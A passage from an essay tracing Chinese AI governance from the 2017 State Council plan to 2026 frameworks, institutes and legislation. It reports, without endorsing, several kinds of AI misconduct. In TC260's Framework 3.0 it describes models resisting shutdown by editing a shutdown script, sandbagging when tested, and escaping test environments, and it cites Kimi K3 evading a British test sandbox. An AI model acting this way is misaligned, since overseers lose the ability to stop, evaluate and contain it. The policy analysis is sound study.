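The choice of drafters probably explains this. The internet regulator, whose main job is controlling online content, had helped issue the "Internet Plus" AI plan of 2016, but Vice Minister Li Meng did not name it among the main drafters of the 2017 plan. Those were the science ministry, the engineering academy and the economic planners, who had less reason to think about news apps. The Party's general interest in control was therefore not enough to get a concern into the plan without an office to write the clause.

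### Expert warnings

If warnings about advanced AI had shaped the safety clauses, the plan should name the danger or fund research on it. Its mention of "robot alienation" is the only part that might do either. There should also be evidence that the warnings reached leaders before July 2017, but Cai Shushan, the only philosopher known to have advised them before then, told them not to worry.

Ding's figures suggest that few Chinese researchers belonged to the international networks in which these warnings spread. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, had funded 37 researchers to work on AI safety, none of them at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its open letter against autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Some people in China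 were worried, including Huang Tiejun and Jiang Xiaoyuan, who had both discussed superintelligence in 2015, but a drafter who wanted a Chinese expert on the subject would have had few to choose from.

Advice about near-term harms is a more likely influence, though the timing weakens the case for it. Roberts and colleagues observe that Chinese government bodies and companies were slow to write ethical frameworks even after the plan came out.

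Experts could still have introduced the clauses during drafting. Somebody had to read the American documents, choose passages and translate them, and the academy's engineers and their colleagues were well qualified to do it. If so, experts influenced what the plan said about risk through their knowledge of the foreign literature rather than by warning about AI's dangers. Xu Kuangdi's recollection that the authorities "repeatedly urged" experts to consider AI's effect on human life fits this account, because it suggests that officials asked for something on the subject and the experts supplied it.

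### What traced influence looks like

Sheehan has traced ideas in later regulations back to their origins, which nobody has yet done for the 2017 plan. In his four-layer model, the "policy funnel", a real-world change creates a problem, Party ideology limits the acceptable answers, people in the world of ideas argue over them, and the bureaucracy turns some into rules. To trace an idea, he starts with a term or requirement in a finished regulation and works backwards to its first appearance.

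The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms began with the app Toutiao. In December 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app should not push any values on its users and needed no editor-in-chief. The Party objected, and in April 2018 the internet regulator had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The regulator then asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee added these algorithms to its list of subjects for regulation.

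The final rules also protect workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described food-delivery riders who ran red lights because their apps gave them so little time. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. In July 2021 seven government agencies told delivery platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times, and in August the internet regulator included worker protections in its draft rules. Advisers who worked on that draft told Sheehan that the article was the reason. An engineering manager at one delivery company also told him that changing its delivery algorithm had become a top priority.

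The rules on deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, show a company's influence. In May 2020 the Tencent Research Institute argued that the word "deepfake" unfairly stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. State media had never used that term before then, but in January 2022 the regulator put it in the title of its draft rules.

Sheehan could not find out how the term reached the drafters, who may have heard it from Tencent's lobbyists or picked it up some other way. The rules may also have covered more than Tencent wanted, because its broader term applied to many harmless products that the regulator then included.

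Sheehan also found a possible case of foreign borrowing. While the regulator was consulting experts on recommendation algorithms, one of them pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies used. China then created a registry of companies' algorithms. New York may have been the model, but a Chinese law professor, Liu Deliang, had called for such a registry in 2016. Sheehan leaves the question open, even with testimony that an expert cited New York's directory during the consultation.

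There is far less evidence for 2017. The internet regulator publishes drafts for comment, so Sheehan could compare versions. No draft of the AI plan is public, and no adviser has said who proposed its safety clauses. The clauses also don't repeat the demands of any Chinese exposé or public outcry. Even the science plan for 2006 to 2020 left a better record of disagreement. Ding recounts that prominent Chinese scientists criticised its draft in a special issue of *Nature* in 2004.

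Sheehan's method still traces the plan's list of tests back to Washington, although it does not show who brought the list to Beijing. It finds no source for "robot alienation", since Wei Dai's search for the phrase turned up little except the plan itself. The drafters could probably explain where both passages came from in a short interview.

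## Whether the early discussion affected policy after 2022

By September 2026, Chinese officials were writing about dangers that the 2017 plan had left out. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, described AI models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers and increasingly improve themselves. Warnings about superintelligence had little effect on the 2017 plan, but early expert discussion may still have contributed to this change by giving the government people to consult and phrases to use once AI became far more capable. The rival explanation is that ChatGPT, foreign scientists and international summits changed Chinese policy after 2022, and would have done so without any earlier debate in China.

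### From ChatGPT to a Party decision

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed the Chinese debate within months. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, dates the first signs of concern about catastrophic risk among China's leading scientists to about 2020, but thinks the subject was still marginal two years later. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on catastrophic risk with prominent computer scientists from China and the West.

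In October 2023 Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles for international rules, including keeping AI under human control. A few weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where China and 28 other parties signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Sheehan points out that the declaration required nothing new of China and that Chinese officials had another reason to sign, which was their fear of being excluded from international rule-making.

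In July 2024 the Party leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, and called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". *Anquan* is ambiguous here, as elsewhere, but Sheehan reasonably concludes from the sentence's position that the Party probably had large-scale accidents in mind, not censorship. The sentence follows food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity in a passage on public safety, and the leadership dealt with AI-generated content in another section.

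The Party's official explanation of the decision was less forward-looking. It mentioned risks to employment, privacy and "norms of international relations", three of the harms the State Council had listed in the 2017 plan. The last is unusual enough that the officials who wrote the explanation probably reused the old list. If so, some of the plan's wording on risk was still in use seven years later, but that wording concerned near-term harms.

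### The people who were already in place

The best evidence for a delayed effect is the later careers of the experts. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses dozens of interviews to trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association launched in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris, and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. Singer et al. see the association as a victory for a group that had long warned of catastrophic risk, and trace the concern behind it to a few Chinese scientists in the late 2010s.

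Xue Lan had sat on the Strategic Advisory Committee since 2017 and chaired the committee that wrote the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms. In October 2023 he co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned unchecked progress could lead to human extinction. They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xue led the drafting of a July 2024 report that urged governments to fund safety research and share the results as a public good. He then helped build the association.

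Zeng Yi had been writing about long-term risk since the Beijing principles of 2019. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments, and a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July of that year he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements, also quotes China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, who compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" at the same briefing and said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". There is no evidence that Zeng influenced Zhang's speech, but it expressed a similar worry, several months before the Bletchley summit.

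Zeng's link to the association is more specific. In a September 2024 speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. Five months later the association launched under a Chinese name with exactly that meaning. Its English name reverses the order, putting safety before development.

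Two more of the seven people on the 2019 Governance Committee lead institutions that belong to the association. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zhou Bowen, who was at JD.com in 2019, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. More than half of the committee became connected to China's main body on advanced AI risk. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who publicised the launch, had also led work on a set of AI principles by 2019.

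These careers are better evidence for the influence of early positions than of early ideas. Apart from the 2021 norms, the warnings that Singer and his co-authors attribute to Xue date from 2023 or later. Zhou Bowen has said that he had thought about general AI since 2016, but according to Logogram his public work on safety is more recent. The early committees gave such people standing with the government, which they could use to raise safety concerns that some of them took up later.

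The association also has little power. Singer and his co-authors found few signs that it tests models itself, as the British and American institutes do, and they think the government supports it mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) likewise presents it as a way to join those discussions, after other countries had left China out of their network of institutes. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* describes the association as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and suggests that the government had not yet decided how to approach the subject.

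### How the wording on control developed

Chinese documents of the past decade contain a few phrases about human control and future AI that allow a rough comparison.

| Document | Issued by | On human control or more advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | State Council | "Safe, reliable and controllable" AI; research on "robot alienation" |
| Principles, 2019 | Governance Committee | Research on the potential risks of more advanced AI |
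| Ethical norms, 2021 | Governance Committee | AI "always under human control"; people may halt a system |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Xi Jinping | AI always under human control |
| Framework 1.0, 2024 | TC260 | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Foreign Ministry | "A widely recognized safety governance framework" |
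| Framework 2.0, 2025 | TC260 | A sudden leap in intelligence; "circuit breakers" for extreme situations |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | TC260 | Self-improvement already visible; study of shared rules for catastrophic risk |

The phrase about human control has the clearest history. A science ministry committee used it in 2021, and Sheehan thinks Xi's initiative two years later echoes it. TC260 wrote its first framework to implement that initiative, according to the introduction to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition made for European standards bodies. Xi used the phrase again in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, when he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. TC260 copied nearly the whole sentence into Framework 3.0 two months later.

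This is reasonable evidence that later policy took wording from an early document. It would be stronger if a drafter of the 2023 initiative had named the 2021 norms as a source, because people in many countries write about keeping machines under human control and the wording could have come from elsewhere. By 2026, drafters of standards could quote Xi and did not need to refer to the norms.

Framework 1.0's more detailed warnings have no such precedent in the government's early documents, including the 2019 principles and 2021 norms. NDTV's *Explained*, a Reuters report from September 2026, summarises the framework's scenario, in which future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. This resembles Nick Bostrom's argument, which Gao Wen, Huang and their colleagues had set out in the engineering academy's journal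 in 2021, but by 2024 TC260 could have found the same ideas in dozens of foreign reports. The mention of self-awareness fits an older Chinese habit of linking strong AI to consciousness, but this is only weak evidence of a domestic source.

TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which until 2023 had treated AI mainly as a matter of public opinion. The concern had therefore moved from the science ministry to a much stronger part of the government. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that many of China's leading specialists in AI policy and testing contributed to Framework 2.0, along with companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Its drafters wanted humans to make the final decision at critical stages and to have a "one-click control" for emergencies. They also warned that terrorists might use AI to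 learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. The framework is guidance for developers and regulators, and is not binding until officials turn it into standards or rules.

Framework 3.0 describes reported incidents as well as possible risks. In a box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 cites industry reports of a model that altered a shutdown script so that it could continue its task, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and others that broke out of a test environment into real systems. The committee wants prompt action on risks to human survival but still calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, a clearer ranking than the 2017 plan gave.

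China's broader strategies have changed less. *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University report by Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), describes the work that followed the 2025 action plan mostly as open-source models, training and infrastructure for developing countries. In discussing the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, it mentions a strategy for joint innovation in models, chips, cloud computing and applications. On safety, it cites Framework 2.0 instead. Long-term risk seems to have entered specialised guidance and speeches about international cooperation more easily than the plans that direct investment.

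### ChatGPT, foreign colleagues and the summits

The timing is strong evidence that the early discussion was not the main cause, since officials had experts' warnings available before they acted on them. According to Logogram, Huang Tiejun has expected general AI around 2045 since 2015. In the years before ChatGPT, he sat on a government committee and co-wrote a paper on loss of control, yet policy hardly changed. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua University, told a conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still "so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks were unpredictable.

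Many other scientists changed their emphasis after ChatGPT appeared. Sheehan told Colville that in 2022 he would have said that people in China discussed AI safety in private and that it had little place even in mainstream technical research. By September 2024, several of the country's best-known computer scientists had spoken publicly about losing control of AI. Sheehan also thought the Party's leaders had come to see AI governance as a matter of national power and international position, too important to leave to the internet regulator.

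The most influential of these scientists was Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He was on neither the 2017 advisory committee nor the 2019 Governance Committee. He had mentioned safety in talks since about 2020, and from 2023 he did so more often and more urgently. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024 he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Gao Wen, who had lectured to the Politburo in 2018, did not share this urgency and told the same conference that general AI was a distant possibility.

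Andrew Yao helped to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on joint statements. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that developers should not cross, and the head of the Chinese start-up Zhipu signed the proposal. At a summit in Seoul two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join a set of international safety commitments.

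The idea of a Chinese safety institute also came from abroad. Singer and his co-authors trace it to Bletchley, where Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject at a conference in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* reports that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, publicly called for a Chinese institute the next month. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become that institute.

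But outside events do not explain everything, because other governments reacted to them differently. France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, and neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. A month later, when interest in catastrophic risk was fading at the summits, the founders of the Chinese association raised it again. One likely reason for the difference is who led the Chinese effort. Zeng had held this concern since at least 2019, but the debate around the 2017 plan had little influence on Andrew Yao, who mattered at least as much.

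The early discussion therefore probably affected who spoke for China and some of the words they used. ChatGPT and the international response explain much better why the government began to listen in 2023 and where most of the detailed ideas came from.

### The 2025 aims for law and safety assessment

In its 2017 plan, the State Council wanted China to have the beginnings of a legal and ethical system for AI by 2025, along with the ability to control AI and assess its safety.

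China has many narrow rules on AI. Yao Xu and colleagues list rules or standards for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI, services that imitate human company, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). A revised Cybersecurity Law with provisions on AI took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after the deadline, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

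China does not have a general AI law. Scholars circulated an unofficial draft in August 2023, and for a while an official one seemed likely to follow quickly, but the State Council's legislative plan for 2025 did not include one. A year earlier, Sheehan had told Colville that the law was delayed because officials preferred "small, fast, flexible" rules and had seen the European Union rethink its AI law when ChatGPT appeared late in the process. China's own deepfake rules had come out five days before ChatGPT and needed a supplement within months. The government also wanted to help AI companies grow.

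Officials have promised faster progress on AI legislation in 2026, but have made little visible progress so far. In March the legislature's annual report mentioned only further research on AI legislation, according to *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026). In May the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation", but The National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows no AI law among the 14 bills that ministries were to submit that year. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, repeated the promise and also promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

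The 2017 plan had singled out liability for research, and the courts were the first to act on the issue. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first general guidance on AI disputes. Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026), published on 4 December, explains that a developer or user is normally liable only if at fault. Judges should consider how autonomous the system was, what precautions were feasible and whether the user could have foreseen the harm. The guidance applies existing laws and is not a substitute for an AI law.

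The State Council met its legal aim as worded in the plan, because it had asked only for an initial system, and a collection of narrow rules can count as one. Anyone who expected a law covering AI as a whole would say it did not meet the aim.

Progress on safety assessment has varied with the danger being assessed. The government can test chatbots for forbidden political content and force companies to correct them. Entrepreneurs told Sheehan in 2024 that the internet regulator was constantly testing their models and revising what counted as unacceptable. This system of assessment and control works, but it serves a purpose that the 2017 plan's passage on testing did not mention.

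The government missed its aim on dangerous abilities and loss of control. In September 2025, less than four months before the deadline, Framework 2.0 still recommended that China establish "an AI safety assessment system". The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy and the research academy CAICT had tested models for some catastrophic risks, but Singer and his co-authors found the quality of this work hard to judge. In January 2026, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* described defences for AI as still exploratory and safety testing as increasingly difficult. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to NDTV.

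In 2017 the State Council set a date for an ability that nobody yet knew how to build. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that neither China nor the United States has a fully mature system for governing the most advanced AI.

### How observers read the record in 2026

MIRI is hopeful, arguing in its July 2026 memo that China has consistently shown willingness to engage on global AI governance "since at least 2017". It cites the 2017 plan as its first evidence. It also quotes Xi, who said in his July speech that he wanted to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who in January 2025 called reckless competition between countries a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

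The statements are real, and some come from the highest level. But MIRI campaigns for international limits on superintelligence, so it has reason to look for willing partners, and it selected quotations rather than rules or cases of enforcement. It also dates the association's founding to June 2025, four months after the actual date. Its claim of continuity is partly right, since the 2017 plan called for China to take part in global governance. But the plan contained almost nothing about loss of control, so Xi's speech was as much a change of subject as a continuation.

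Sceptics could cite events in September 2026. Researchers at the American company Anthropic had warned that AI might kill everyone, and several heads of American AI companies had called for slower development. China Daily dismissed the executives' appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering". The next day he called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", as PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. The two remarks are compatible if the government accepts the danger exists but rejects an American plan for dealing with it.

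According to CNA, Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable, and do not plan around extinction. Brian Tse, whose organisation Concordia AI works on AI safety in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, argues that for China the main danger is technology escaping the order of state and society, and notes that Framework 3.0 counts foreign export controls among AI's safety risks. China's minister of state security was worried that month about what American models could do to Chinese infrastructure, which is also a familiar kind of security concern.

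Companies' behaviour also supports the sceptics. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was uneven elsewhere too. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer at the time, did not join a second round of domestic commitments. Sheehan and Singer take a middle position, arguing that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk in both words and practice, but that its safety work, once mostly symbolic, may be becoming substantive as it grows more technical.

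China has acted on international cooperation as well as making speeches about it. On 4 November 2026 senior legislators reviewed a draft decision to ratify the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026). TC260 expects the organisation to help countries coordinate their safety rules. Yao Xu and colleagues describe it chiefly as a platform for cooperation with developing countries, which could be useful to China even if the organisation never restrained any AI developers.
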